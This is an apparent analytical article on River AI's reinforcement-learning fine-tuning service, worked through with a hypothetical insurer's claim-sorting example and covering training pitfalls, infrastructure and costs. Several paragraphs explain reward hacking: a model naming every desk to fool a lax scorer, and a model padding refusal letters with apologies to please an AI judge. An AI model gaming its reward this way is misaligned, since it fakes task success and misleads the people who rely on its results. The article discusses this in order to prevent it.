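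The insurer can then run the chosen checkpoint through River's service. To be cautious, it could start by having the model sort new claims for a month without acting on the answers, while staff keep sorting as before, because new claims may differ from old ones. If the insurer started covering electric scooters last spring, for example, both the archive and the set-aside claims would contain few scooter claims, so the test would not show whether the model sorts them poorly. Sequoia Capital also recommends comparing the old and new models on live work to check that the new one improves a result the company cares about, and then repeating the cycle with the new data.

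### How far a customer gets without expertise

"You don't need a ton of expertise in reinforcement learning at all," Babuschkin told General Catalyst. This is believable for writing and launching the program, which needs only a handful of River's commands. A coding agent can write the rest, helped by the public recipes for similar services. But a program can run without errors and still produce a bad model.

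One way this happens is that the base model never succeeds. This is fairly unlikely when the model chooses among three desks, since even a random guess is right a third of the time. Suppose the insurer instead wants the model to calculate payouts, which takes 12 steps, and the base model gets each step right 60 percent of the time. It would then get all 12 right in about 0.2 percent of attempts. Only 1.7 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. The model would learn nothing from the rest, so nearly all the money the insurer spent on sampling would be wasted.

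A very easy task wastes money too. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, all eight of its answers are correct for about two-thirds of the claims, and it learns nothing from those claims.

A customer can spot both problems without special knowledge by sampling from the base model before training and counting the successes. Fixing the payout task takes more expertise. The insurer could first fine-tune the model on worked calculations, start with simpler claims, or give partial credit for each correct step. Partial credit is risky, because the model may learn to collect points for the easy steps and never finish the calculation.

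Other tasks, such as writing a tactful refusal letter, have no reliable score. If the insurer uses another AI model as the judge, it should test the judge first. Staff could read 100 pairs of letters and mark the more tactful one in each. If the judge picks the same letter as staff in 90 pairs, its scores are probably usable. Agreement on only 55 pairs is little better than chance, and training on those scores would mainly teach the model the judge's quirks.

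Group-relative scores can also magnify mistakes in the archive. Suppose a clerk once sent an injury claim to the payment desk and the archive records that as correct. A well-trained model picks the injury desk in seven of eight attempts and the payment desk in one. The scoring program gives the one wrong answer +2.65 and each of the seven right ones −0.38. As the model improves, it repeats the archive's errors less often, so each answer that does repeat one is reinforced more strongly. The insurer can limit the damage by reviewing the claims on which the model's answers most often differ from the archive. That review requires experienced claims staff more than a machine learning specialist.

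A model can also exploit a scoring rule, earning the reward without doing the task. If the insurer's program checks only whether the right desk appears somewhere in the answer, the model can earn full marks by naming all three desks every time. Some attempts will name several desks by chance and score well more often, so each update will make such answers more common. The reward will climb towards 100 percent while the sorting becomes useless. The fix is easy in this case, because the program can require exactly one desk, in a fixed format, at the end of the answer.

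Exploitation is harder to catch when a model is the judge. If the judge likes apologies, the custom model may learn to apologize at length in every refusal letter, and some of those apologies could read as an admission that the insurer owes money. The penalty for drifting from the base model slows this down but doesn't remove the incentive. The insurer's best protection is to have someone read a few dozen answers at every checkpoint, preferably someone who would have to deal with the complaints. (A model that learns to cheat in training may also misbehave in other ways, which is a wider safety problem.)

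Some mistakes do take knowledge of reinforcement learning to notice. Suppose the insurer decides that injury claims matter most and raises the reward for sorting one correctly from 1 to 10. In the usual form of GRPO, this changes nothing. With two correct answers out of eight, the average rises from 0.25 to 2.5 and the standard deviation from 0.433 to 4.33, so the correct answers still score +1.73. To give injury claims more weight, the insurer has to include more of them in each batch or skip dividing by the standard deviation, as the recipe on Mintlify does. A good coding agent might point this out if someone asked it to review the scoring, but someone who doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to ask.

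Having too few examples is often the hardest failure to fix. A run of 57 updates with 64 claims each uses 3,648 claims. A small broker with 40 old claims would have to use each one about 91 times, and its model could memorize the 40 answers. The insurer can have the same problem if only a dozen of its 20,000 claims involve staged accidents. It could use an AI model to write more examples, and Sequoia Capital suggests adding such synthetic data to real data. But the invented accidents will reflect the patterns that the AI model associates with fraud, so an investigator should check them against real cases.

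Babuschkin's statement about expertise makes the work sound easier than it is. When he told General Catalyst how quickly a customer could set up a complex run, he said "we can implement", and he has worked on reinforcement learning for ten years. Someone with that background would probably see the problem with the tenfold reward immediately. An insurer without such a person could sensibly start with a project like claim sorting, where a program can check every answer and the staff can already recognize mistakes.

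## What River runs behind the API, and what a training run costs

The insurer's training program can run on an ordinary laptop because it only sends commands and scores answers, while River's machines do the heavy calculation. In its press release, River AI lists three problems it handles for customers: fast weight transfers, sampling-training consistency and elastic compute. It doesn't explain how it solves them, but other companies' accounts of their own solutions suggest that training LoRA adapters, as River does, makes some of this work much easier.

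### Getting new weights to the machines that write answers

A large reinforcement learning service normally keeps two copies of the model, one to write answers and one to calculate updates. The copies often run on separate GPUs and, according to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used model-training library, on very different software. After every update, the copy that writes answers needs the new weights.

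Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* cites a Fireworks figure of 1,024 GiB, or about 1.1 trillion bytes, for a model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each. A fast data center connection, at 400 gigabits a second, would take 22 seconds to send one copy. If the GPUs that write answers have to wait for it, someone pays for that idle time.

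Perplexity, now River's design partner, had published a much faster method before River existed. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perplexity's system updates trillion-weight models in 1.3 seconds, over 100 times faster than existing reinforcement learning software. Each training GPU writes its share of the weights directly into the memory of the GPUs that need it, whereas in the usual approach all the GPUs join a fixed group and exchange data in step. This lets many connections carry data at once, and the system prepares the next weights while it is still sending earlier ones. The setup used 256 GPUs for training and 128 for writing answers, according to a description by Perplexity that the news feed Feedbagel reposted.

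Others have made similar gains. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes how to cut the update time for Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, from 53 seconds to 7.2 by using more memory on the training machines. *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, explains how the company cut the transfer time for each update from 60–90 seconds to 4. Over 100 updates, this reduces the total from 100–150 minutes to about 7.

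Another option, which Fireworks uses, is to compare the old and new weights bit by bit and send only a compressed record of the differences. One update changes most weights so little that many of their stored bits stay the same, and long runs of unchanged bits compress well. Fireworks AI's *Own your intelligence* puts the reduction at up to tenfold, which would bring 1,024 GiB down to about 100 GiB.

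An adapter reduces the load far more. The base model's weights never change, so both copies already have them, and only the adapter has to move. An adapter is only megabytes in size, according to Fireworks AI's *Make Kimi K3 Yours*. Even a 500-megabyte adapter would cross the 400-gigabit connection in a hundredth of a second. Babuschkin told General Catalyst that adapters let a customer sample from a model while updating it "with very low overhead".

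Fast weight transfer is therefore less impressive in River's service than it would be in one that offered full fine-tuning. River has to load the entire base model whenever it starts another machine, but not after every update.

### When the two copies disagree

Reinforcement learning assumes that the model being trained wrote the answers. This isn't quite true if one program generates the answers and another trains the model, because the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same text even when the model's weights are identical.

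For any token, the size of the disagreement is the ratio

w = (probability in the training software) / (probability in the sampling software).

If the training software gives a token a probability of 0.40 and the sampling software gave it 0.50, the ratio w is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means the two probabilities are equal.

Small gaps compound because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the sampling software gives every token in a 1,000-token answer a 2 percent higher probability than the training software does. Their probabilities for the whole answer then differ by a factor of 1.02 to the power of 1,000, or about 398 million. If each 2 percent gap were randomly up or down, most would cancel out, and the typical factor would be about 1.9. Some gap in one direction is unavoidable, because the sampling software picked the tokens and so, on average, gave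 them slightly higher probabilities than the training software does.

Fireworks AI warns that small differences can make the reward collapse while everything appears to be working. A customer such as the insurer would find this hard to diagnose, because neither the data nor the scoring program would be the cause.

One remedy is to multiply each token's contribution to the update by w, known as an importance weight. In the example above, the sampling software produces the token 25 percent more often than the training software would (0.50 against 0.40), and a weight of 0.8 cancels the excess. If the token belongs to a correct answer with a score of +1.73, it counts as +1.38 instead.

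A large weight can give one token too much influence. If the sampling software gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.02, the weight is 20, and that token can outweigh a whole sentence. Training programs therefore often cap the weight, for example at 2. The cap leaves some of the error uncorrected but prevents a few odd tokens from dominating the update. Weighting each token separately also avoids the factor of 398 million. With a single weight for the entire answer, the answer would have almost no effect on the update.

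Preventing the disagreement is better, and Fireworks works on several causes, including rounding. Between 1 and 2, the usual 8-bit format can store only eight values, 0.125 apart, while BF16, a common 16-bit format, can store 128. A weight of 1.05 becomes 1 in the 8-bit format and about 1.047 in BF16. Perplexity's fast transfer went from BF16 on the training side to 8 bits on the other, so the two sides held slightly different numbers. Fireworks uses matching formats on both sides.

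Even when number formats match, the order of a calculation can change its result. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three digits. If it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because 100.4 rounds down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs add up millions of numbers in an order that depends on the program, so Fireworks also matches the low-level programs that do the arithmetic.

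Tiny numerical differences can have large effects in mixture-of-experts models like the Qwen model in River's example. These models contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If two experts score 0.301 and 0.300, a rounding difference can reverse their order and send the token through a different expert. Fireworks records which experts the model used when it wrote an answer and makes the training software use the same ones.

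Fireworks checks the result by running the same text through both programs and measuring the average gap. It gives no figures in its announcement for the gap or for how much each correction helps, and River gives none either. River's published example uses the same 8-bit Qwen model for sampling and training, which would remove one source of disagreement if River's training software calculates with the 8-bit weights.

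The two programs can also end up with different tokens for the same answer. Suppose the insurer's model is an agent that looks up a policy, reads it and then decides. Between these turns, a program converts the model's tokens into text and back. The model may have written "unhappy" as two tokens, "un" and "happy", and the conversion may return it as one. The training software would then adjust the probability of a token that the model never chose. LMSYS (2026) describes a fix in Miles, a software package for reinforcement learning, that keeps the model's original tokens and converts only the new messages. Sorting each claim in a single answer mostly avoids this problem, but more ambitious projects will run into it.

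Some disagreement is deliberate. To keep all its GPUs busy, Fireworks can start generating the next batch of answers while the training software is still working on the previous one. Those answers come from slightly old weights, and Fireworks limits how old those weights can be. This saves time but widens the gap that the importance weights have to correct.

### Many customers on one base model

If the insurer rented its own GPUs, they would sit idle between training runs. Adapters let a supplier fill those idle hours with other customers' work, because the customers can share one copy of the base model. The model computes Wx + BAx at each matrix. W is the same for every customer, so the machine can calculate Wx for a mixed batch of requests together, then add each customer's BAx. Reading W from memory takes up much of the time spent generating text, and reading it once for 50 requests takes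 far less time than reading it 50 times.

The saving in memory is just as large. Suppose 50 customers train the 35-billion-weight Qwen model, which takes up 35 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. Separate copies would need 1,750 gigabytes, while one shared copy with 50 adapters of 200 megabytes each needs 45 gigabytes. Fireworks AI says in *Make Kimi K3 Yours* that this makes the marginal cost of each new fine-tune close to zero. It also offers to merge an adapter permanently into the base weights so that the custom model runs at full speed, but that copy can then no longer serve customers who need the original weights.

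Sharing machines makes it practical to bill by the token. The supplier doesn't have to reserve machines for the insurer, so it can charge only for the tokens the insurer's run processes, while other customers use the remaining capacity. River AI's marketplace listing advertises "autoscaling" capacity, which means adding and removing machines as demand changes. Perplexity's transfer method suits this better than the usual one, which relies on a fixed group of GPUs and can't easily add another in the middle of a run.

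The customer gives up some control in return. A Fireworks run can take twice as long when the shared machines are busy. The choice of base models is also limited, since sharing is worthwhile only when enough customers want the same one. Thinking Machines retired 19 base models from Tinker on 12 June 2026, and customers can no longer train or run adapters for them there. Full fine-tuning doesn't work with this arrangement because each customer ends up with a different W, and Fireworks sells it on dedicated machines.

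### What 100 updates cost

Suppose the insurer plans a run of 100 updates, with 64 claims per update, eight answers per claim and an average of 2,000 tokens per answer. The model would write 51,200 answers, or 102.4 million tokens.

River's price for training on them is hard to establish. Two reported prices, $1.00 and $12.84 per million training tokens, presumably apply to a small and a large base model. At those prices, the insurer's training would cost about $102 or $1,315. The marketplace listing confirms neither price, because it shows that River sells credits worth one cent each but not how many credits a million tokens use. According to AWS's automatic summary of the offer, River also charges for storing checkpoints, discounts repeated prompt text and quotes prices for long contexts on request. All charges are non-refundable.

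Both totals also leave out the cost of writing the answers. Tinker's published prices show how much that matters. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists separate rates for reading prompts, writing answers and training. At the rates of mid-November 2026, the insurer's run would cost the following, before any charge for the claims themselves:

| Base model on Tinker | Training | Writing answers | Total |
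|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | $121 | $137 | $257 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $510 | $369 | $879 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $496 | $562 | $1,058 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1,493 | $1,244 | $2,737 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,277 | $2,560 | $5,837 |

For the Qwen model and Kimi K2.6, writing the answers costs more than training on them. If River's $1.00 price is for the Qwen model, River charges 15 percent less than Tinker for training, but its rate for writing answers could cancel that small discount.

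The claims add to the bill because the training software has to process them along with the answers. If each claim is 1,000 tokens long and is processed once for each of its eight answers, the insurer would send another 51.2 million tokens through training. On Tinker's Qwen model, this would raise the total from $257 to about $324, even with the discount for repeated text. If the insurer also left its 6,000 tokens of sorting rules in every prompt, it would pay about $714. That is a good reason to drop the rules from the prompt before training, provided the model can still choose the right desk often enough to learn.

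Long contexts can raise the price further. Thinking Machines charges $4.84 per million training tokens for Kimi K2.6 with up to 32,000 tokens of context, and $15.40 with up to 128,000. An insurer won't need the longer context to sort letters, but might need it to train an agent that reads entire case files.

Fireworks AI bills for the same three things as Tinker. In *Make Kimi K3 Yours*, it prices a small run of about 20 updates and 860,000 training tokens at about $65, including sampling. That is about $76 per million training tokens, so the insurer's 102.4 million tokens would cost about $7,700. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so the fair comparison is with Kimi K3.1 Pro on Tinker, at $5,837. The comparison is still loose because the Fireworks price includes the cost of reading prompts, which the table leaves out.

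Customers who train a lot can save money by renting GPUs by the hour. In *Tinker Model Pricing*, a blog post for the cloud company Beam, Huynh (2026) estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw computing power for small models. Together AI lists Nvidia's B200 chips for training at $11 an hour each, temporarily discounted to $9. At the full price, the $257 for the Qwen run would rent eight of them for almost three hours. The insurer would save money if those eight chips could generate and train on more than about 9,700 tokens a second, which they probably could because the model uses only 3 billion weights per token. But the insurer would then have to handle weight transfer and consistency itself, or hire someone who can.

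For an occasional user, computing costs little compared with staff time. The insurer's $324 run costs as much as a little over three hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. The insurer should also expect to pay for runs that fail. Ten attempts would cost $3,240, so the number of attempts can matter more than a 15 percent difference in price. *Technical Implementation*, a Tinker user's account of a reinforcement learning project, describes a run in which the rewards did not rise steadily. That run used a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, with 64 prompts per update and 16 answers to each. It processed 188 million tokens and cost $44.50, well below what the same volume would cost at the current prices in the table.

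River's prices for running a model are easier to find. *River API Pricing*, a page of the price index ModelIndex.ai, listed four models on River on 10 November, and River was not the cheapest supplier of any of them. It charged $3.52 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3, compared with $12.15 for sampling from the same model on Tinker. If River charges the same low rate during training, the insurer would pay $360 for the model's answers instead of $1,244. That saving would be much larger than the 15 percent on training, but River's listing doesn't show whether the two rates are the same.

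The index also put River's average uptime at 54.4 percent, which would make the service too unreliable for sorting live claims. But the index had no speed measurements for River, so its tests may have been at fault. The insurer could check the uptime by sending River a request every few minutes for a week.

### Whether a complex run can finish in 20 minutes

River said in its press release that a complex run takes 15 to 20 minutes to complete, while Babuschkin said one takes that long to implement. Both statements appeared on 11 August, so one is probably a loose paraphrase of the other.

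To complete the insurer's run in 15 to 20 minutes, River would have to finish each of the 100 updates in 9 to 12 seconds. The model can write the eight answers to each of the 64 claims in parallel, but it has to generate the tokens within an answer one after another. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K2.5 is Live on Fireworks* advertises speeds of up to 200 tokens a second for that model. At that speed, a 2,000-token answer takes 10 seconds, and 100 rounds of answers take almost 17 minutes. River could only just finish in the time it claims if it did all the scoring and training while the model was writing.

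That calculation also underestimates the time, because some answers are longer than average. If the longest answer in each batch had 8,000 tokens and training couldn't continue until it was finished, generating the answers alone would take 67 minutes. An agent that uses other software also has to wait for that software to respond.

Published timings from other companies support the same conclusion. The 20-update run on Kimi K3 takes Fireworks 30 to 60 minutes, or 90 to 180 seconds per update, so 100 updates would take between two and a half and five hours. Prime Intellect trained a model of roughly a trillion weights on 28 machines with Nvidia's H200 chips. Each update took just under five minutes, so 100 would take about eight hours. Both models are far larger than the 35-billion-weight Qwen, which should train considerably faster.

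A short run can still be useful. Fireworks trained Kimi K3 on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining a few given numbers to reach a target. The model started about 80 percent of the way to its goal in most cases and was close to perfect after about ten updates. At 90 to 180 seconds each, ten updates take 15 to 30 minutes. River's press release could therefore be right about an easy task or a small model, but it is unlikely to be right about most runs that a specialist would call complex. River has not named the model, the number of updates or the answer length, so no one can check the claim.

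Babuschkin's version requires much less of the hardware, since a coding agent can write a few hundred lines in minutes. The insurer should plan on an afternoon to start a run and the rest of the day or the night to finish it.

### Savings compared with what?

River's promise of "two to four times the cost savings" is ambiguous. Read literally, it compares River's savings with somebody else's, but River more likely means that its customers pay between a quarter and a half as much as they would for a closed-source alternative. River doesn't name the alternative or the task, and the savings depend heavily on both.

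A company could instead customize a closed model through OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service, which lets customers adjust OpenAI's models without receiving the weights. According to OpenAI's *Billing guide for the reinforcement fine tuning API*, the service costs $100 per hour of training, with no charge for time spent checking files or waiting in the queue. The $324 that the insurer's run would cost on Tinker can stand in for River's price. At that price, River would cost half as much as OpenAI if OpenAI's training took six and a half hours, a quarter as much if it took 13, and more than OpenAI if it took two.

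This comparison will soon have little practical use. OpenAI no longer lets new organizations start training jobs and is winding down self-service fine-tuning by 6 January 2027, according to CostBench, a price comparison site. That should help River more than a price advantage would, because businesses that want to customize a model will have one fewer closed option.

If River instead means the cost of using a finished model, the saving depends on how many requests the business sends and how small a custom model can be and still do the job. A claim of two to four times would then be modest for a small model and optimistic for a very large one.

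The figure doesn't appear to describe River's advantage over other companies that customize open-weight models. River would have to charge about 59 cents per million training tokens to be half the price of Tinker for the Qwen model, and the lowest reported price is $1.00. Fireworks similarly reports, also without naming a baseline, that teams get two to four times more iterations from the same training budget.

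The insurer can settle the question for its own task by running the same ten updates with its real claims on River and on Tinker, then comparing the time, the bill and the number of correct answers. Ten updates would cost about $32 at Tinker's prices for the Qwen model, and the program would need few changes to run on both.

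## Whether a customized open model can replace a rented one

In autumn 2026, Babuschkin claimed that tuned open-weight models can beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the strongest closed models, on particular tasks for less than 1 percent of the cost. River's August press release claimed a far smaller saving of "two to four times". To check Babuschkin's claim, a customer would need to know the task, the base model, the number of test questions and the instructions that the closed models received. Other companies have published tests with many of these details. The custom models usually won, but most cost 4 to 25 percent as much as the closed model.

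### How the cost could fall below 1 percent

River's token prices are not low enough on their own. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists that open model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Opus 5.5, which therefore costs $4 and $20. *River API Pricing* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the cheapest models on River, at $0.12 and $0.48, or 3 and 2.4 percent of Opus's prices.

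The custom model also has to use fewer tokens. Suppose the insurer sends Opus 7,000 tokens per claim, 6,000 of them sorting rules, and gets 500 tokens back. Each claim costs 3.8 cents. A custom model that has learned the rules reads only the 1,000-token claim. If River charges the same for an adapted DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as for the original, each claim costs 0.036 cents, or 0.95 percent as much. Babuschkin's figure is therefore possible. But with a 90 percent discount on the repeated rules, Opus would cost 1.64 cents per claim, and the custom model would cost 2.2 percent as much.

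The share depends even more on which closed model the insurer would otherwise rent. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which performs close to Astra at a much lower price (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*). Sol costs the same per token as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so sorting a claim would cost 1.9 cents. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model for routine work, costs $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). With Luna, sorting a claim would cost 0.095 cents even with all the rules in the prompt, and the custom model would be only 2.6 times cheaper. That is within the "two to four times" River promised in August, so both of River's statements could be true with different baselines. The insurer should compare a custom model with the cheapest closed model that sorts its claims well enough,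 which may not be Opus or Astra.

### Tests on finance, law and search

The investment firm Bridgewater wanted a model to pick out what its investors should read. In Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Bridgewater researchers describe training Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, on Tinker for six tasks, such as deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor and finding where the boilerplate begins in an email. It averaged 84.7 percent accuracy across the tasks, while the best closed model reached 78.2 percent. The custom model made 29.8 percent fewer mistakes and cost 13.8 times less to run.

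Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, has published a benchmark of 1,250 legal tasks with more than 75,000 grading criteria. A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion, since a report on a deal that misses two of ten risks could mislead the client. Fireworks had Kimi K2.6 attempt tasks from the benchmark, kept the good attempts and fine-tuned the model on them. Of the 100 benchmark tasks Fireworks used for testing, the tuned model passed 15 for $84 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 14 for $954.

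Both tests used closed models that are now old. *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), by Noeri, a company that customizes open-weight models for clients, compares Noeri's systems with Opus 5.5, one of the models Babuschkin named. The results below include three of Noeri's eight tests, all with versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the base model. The last column gives the custom model's cost as a share of the closed model's.

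| Task | Base model | Custom model | Best closed model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six financial reading tasks | Qwen3-235B | 84.7% | 78.2% | 7% |
| Harvey's legal tasks, sample of 100 | Kimi K2.6 | 15% | 14% (Opus 4.7) | 9% |
| Harvey's legal tasks, Noeri's test | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 40.5% | 18.5% (Opus 5.5) | 14% |
| Finance and law questions | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66.0% | 55.4% (Opus 5.5) | 25% |
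| The same questions, cheaper setting | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.4% | 55.4% (Opus 5.5) | 4% |
| Business operations | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50.4% | 35.8% (Opus 5.5) | 5% |

A much smaller model comes closer to 1 percent of the cost. Castform, a startup that sells reinforcement learning as a service, trained a 4-billion-weight model to search a company's documents and answer questions from them. In an article for Neon, whose database the system uses, Castform says a typical search with GPT-5.6 Sol costs about 3 cents and takes more than ten seconds, and that small open-weight models are 100 times cheaper. Databricks' *Train Custom Agentic Retrieval Models with Synthetic Data on Neon*, a summary of a Castform talk, gives a figure of 54 times cheaper, or 1.9 percent of the cost.

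Text-to-SQL, the task of turning a plain question into a database query, also suits custom models because a program can check each answer by running the query. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* reports that the best closed models were still 11 points behind human professionals, even with supporting software. Reinforcement learning on Tinker brought a model to human-level accuracy without that software. Snowflake's *Arctic-Text2SQL-R2* describes a tuned model that beat closed models 30 to 150 times its size on Snowflake's own hard test. An untuned Qwen model of similar size scored about 15 points lower, which suggests that training accounted for most of the difference.

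Most of these results come from companies that sell the training, the model or the database. *Schema on the Inside*, by Soni, Chourasia and colleagues, is an exception. They work for the company behind Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform, and built an 8-billion-weight text-to-SQL model for one of its chatbots. A closed model needed a long description of the database with every question, which made it slow and expensive. The insurer's sorting rules create the same problem. The team's decision to build a model is useful evidence because their company doesn't sell this technology, but they too were evaluating their own work.

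### Whether the closed models had an equal chance

Bridgewater put serious effort into prompting the closed models. With a prompt that only stated each task, they averaged about 50 percent accuracy. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions and split the news task's "relevant" label into "interesting" and "uninteresting", which raised accuracy to the mid-70s. Software that rewrites prompts automatically didn't improve it further. The custom model still had the advantage of learning from expert labels, including judgments the experts couldn't put into words, but gaining that advantage is the main reason to train a model.

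The published results don't include the number of documents in Bridgewater's test. If the test used 200 documents, the margin of error on the 6.5-point lead would be about 7.6 points, so the lead could be due to chance. With 2,000 documents, the margin would be about 2.4 points.

The Fireworks result on legal work is much weaker. A lead of one task in 100 means almost nothing, because each model's score has a margin of error of about seven tasks either way. On the share of criteria met, which uses far more data, Opus 4.7 led the tuned model by 0.911 to 0.876. Fireworks also tried reinforcement learning, which raised Kimi from 0.863 to 0.886 over 46 steps. Nearly all of that gain came in the last three steps, and Fireworks measured progress on the same 100 tasks it used for the final score. Almost all of the cost saving came from choosing an open model rather than from fine-tuning it, since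 untuned Kimi passed 11 tasks for $75.

Noeri's leads are too large to be due to chance. It ran most of its tests three times, and its 22-point lead on Harvey's legal tasks is more than five times the standard error of the difference. But Noeri optimizes the software around its model along with the weights, while for Opus it varied only how much reasoning the model did. Opus might have gained from better software too. The results are good evidence that a customized system can beat Opus 5.5 on a narrow task, but weaker evidence that changing the weights caused the improvement.

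Castform's comparison favors the custom model in a different way, by ranking models on their average score on the same reward used to train the custom one. An AI model reads a company document, such as a travel policy with a rule about booking trains 14 days ahead, and writes a question and answer from it. Models earn points for finding the right passage, citing it and answering correctly. A closed model that finds the rule in another document could give the employee the right answer and still lose points for the citation. The test also includes AI-written questions, and employees may ask vaguer ones.

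For a customer planning its own project, Bridgewater's failed attempts are the most useful part of its results. The Qwen model scored 44.8 percent before training. Ordinary GRPO, the method described earlier for the insurer, raised that to 73.5 percent, still below the best closed model. Bridgewater beat the closed model only after it made three changes: it trained on one task per batch, in rotation; capped importance weights in a different way; and penalized the model for drifting from a "teacher". Every 20 steps, it replaced the teacher with the current checkpoint if that checkpoint had set a new record for accuracy. Leaving out any one of the three changes would have put the final model between 72 and 75 percent, below the closed model.

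Bridgewater also had to correct its training data. It first bought labels from non-experts, and models trained on them did poorly because many labels were wrong. It then had a trained model answer the training questions and sent its experts the cases where the model's answer and the label disagreed. Many companies could copy that procedure, but a company that stopped after one standard training run on purchased labels would probably have concluded that renting a model was better.

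### How far open models are behind

The insurer's custom model starts with the abilities of the best suitable open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368.

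The delay grows until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. The closed laboratories' private models may be further ahead. On its own combined index, Epoch AI found an average delay of four months since January 2026.

Public benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months where the questions were public and by 8 to 10 months where they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, says in a passage quoted by 4o4-ai that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

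Even so, the gap is small enough to make Babuschkin's claim more plausible. In October, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its main index, two more than GPT-6 Astra and three fewer than Opus 5.5, according to Willison. An untuned open model was therefore already ahead of Astra on a broad set of tasks, so tuning could probably produce a bigger lead on some narrow ones. But EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that by early December, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on that index.

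A three-month delay matters most for long or varied work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the research group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind and that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, that length grows by a factor of 1.74 in 4.4 months, so if the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open model can handle one of about 7 hours.

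Mozilla concludes that either kind of model can handle tasks under eight hours. This is generous, because the 12-hour figure is the task length at which the closed model succeeds half the time, and an insurer couldn't use a system that sorted only half its claims correctly. But a person can sort a claim in minutes, and both kinds of model should be far more reliable on tasks that short.

Tuning won't give a small model broad ability. Raschka reports in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that VibeThinker-3B, a 3-billion-weight model trained heavily on mathematics and programming, scored 70.2 on a test of graduate-level science questions, while several larger models scored above 80. Its developers never trained it to use tools and advise against expecting it to. If the insurer wanted one assistant to sort claims, write to customers and summarize court rulings, a large general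 model would probably serve it better.

Paying for the strongest model is often wasteful for narrow work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation, though he also thinks closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. Claim sorting is this kind of repetitive work. But the argument against paying for the strongest model also favors cheap closed models such as Luna, and River's pricing is least impressive when compared with theirs.

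### Rented models get better and cheaper

A company that rents gets new models without training anything. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol at its "low" reasoning setting beat GPT-5.5 at "high" on one test of agents. Prices can also fall quickly. Willison noted that OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens in July, and GPT-6 Luna followed in September at $0.10. If the insurer had written a business case in early July with Luna as the alternative, the input price in it would have been ten times too high by the end of September.

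Open models don't always cost less for the same work, because some use many more tokens. In July, GLM-5.2 cost about $0.37 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, while the closed model Grok 4.5 scored higher and cost $0.31, according to Scott's *The open-weight discount just evaporated. Recheck your build-vs-buy math*. Grok cost more per token but used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 43,000 for GLM.

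Soon afterwards, DeepSeek released V4 Flash 0731, an open model that scored almost as well as GLM-5.2 for about $0.028 per task, according to Willison. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, found that token prices also varied widely, with the median leading open model about 15 percent cheaper than GPT-5.2 and the cheapest about 90 percent cheaper. The insurer therefore has to measure the cost per correctly sorted claim for each model it is considering. Training can reduce that cost if it teaches the model to reason more briefly.

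A custom model stays as it is until someone trains it again. When a better base model comes out, the insurer has to train a new adapter, test it and switch over. This should be much cheaper the second time because the insurer can reuse the cleaned archive and the scoring program. The insurer can ignore the new model if the old one already sorts 98 percent of claims correctly, although the supplier may eventually stop running the old base model.

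A custom model's lead lasts longer on some tasks than on others. Bridgewater found that GPT-5.4 cost 43 percent more than GPT-5.2 on its tasks and was only marginally more accurate, so waiting for the next closed model would have gained it little. In law, Opus's score rose from 14 percent with version 4.7 to 18.5 percent with version 5.5. Those figures come from different samples, but the tuned Kimi's 15 percent no longer looks like a lead.

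### Calling a closed model only when needed

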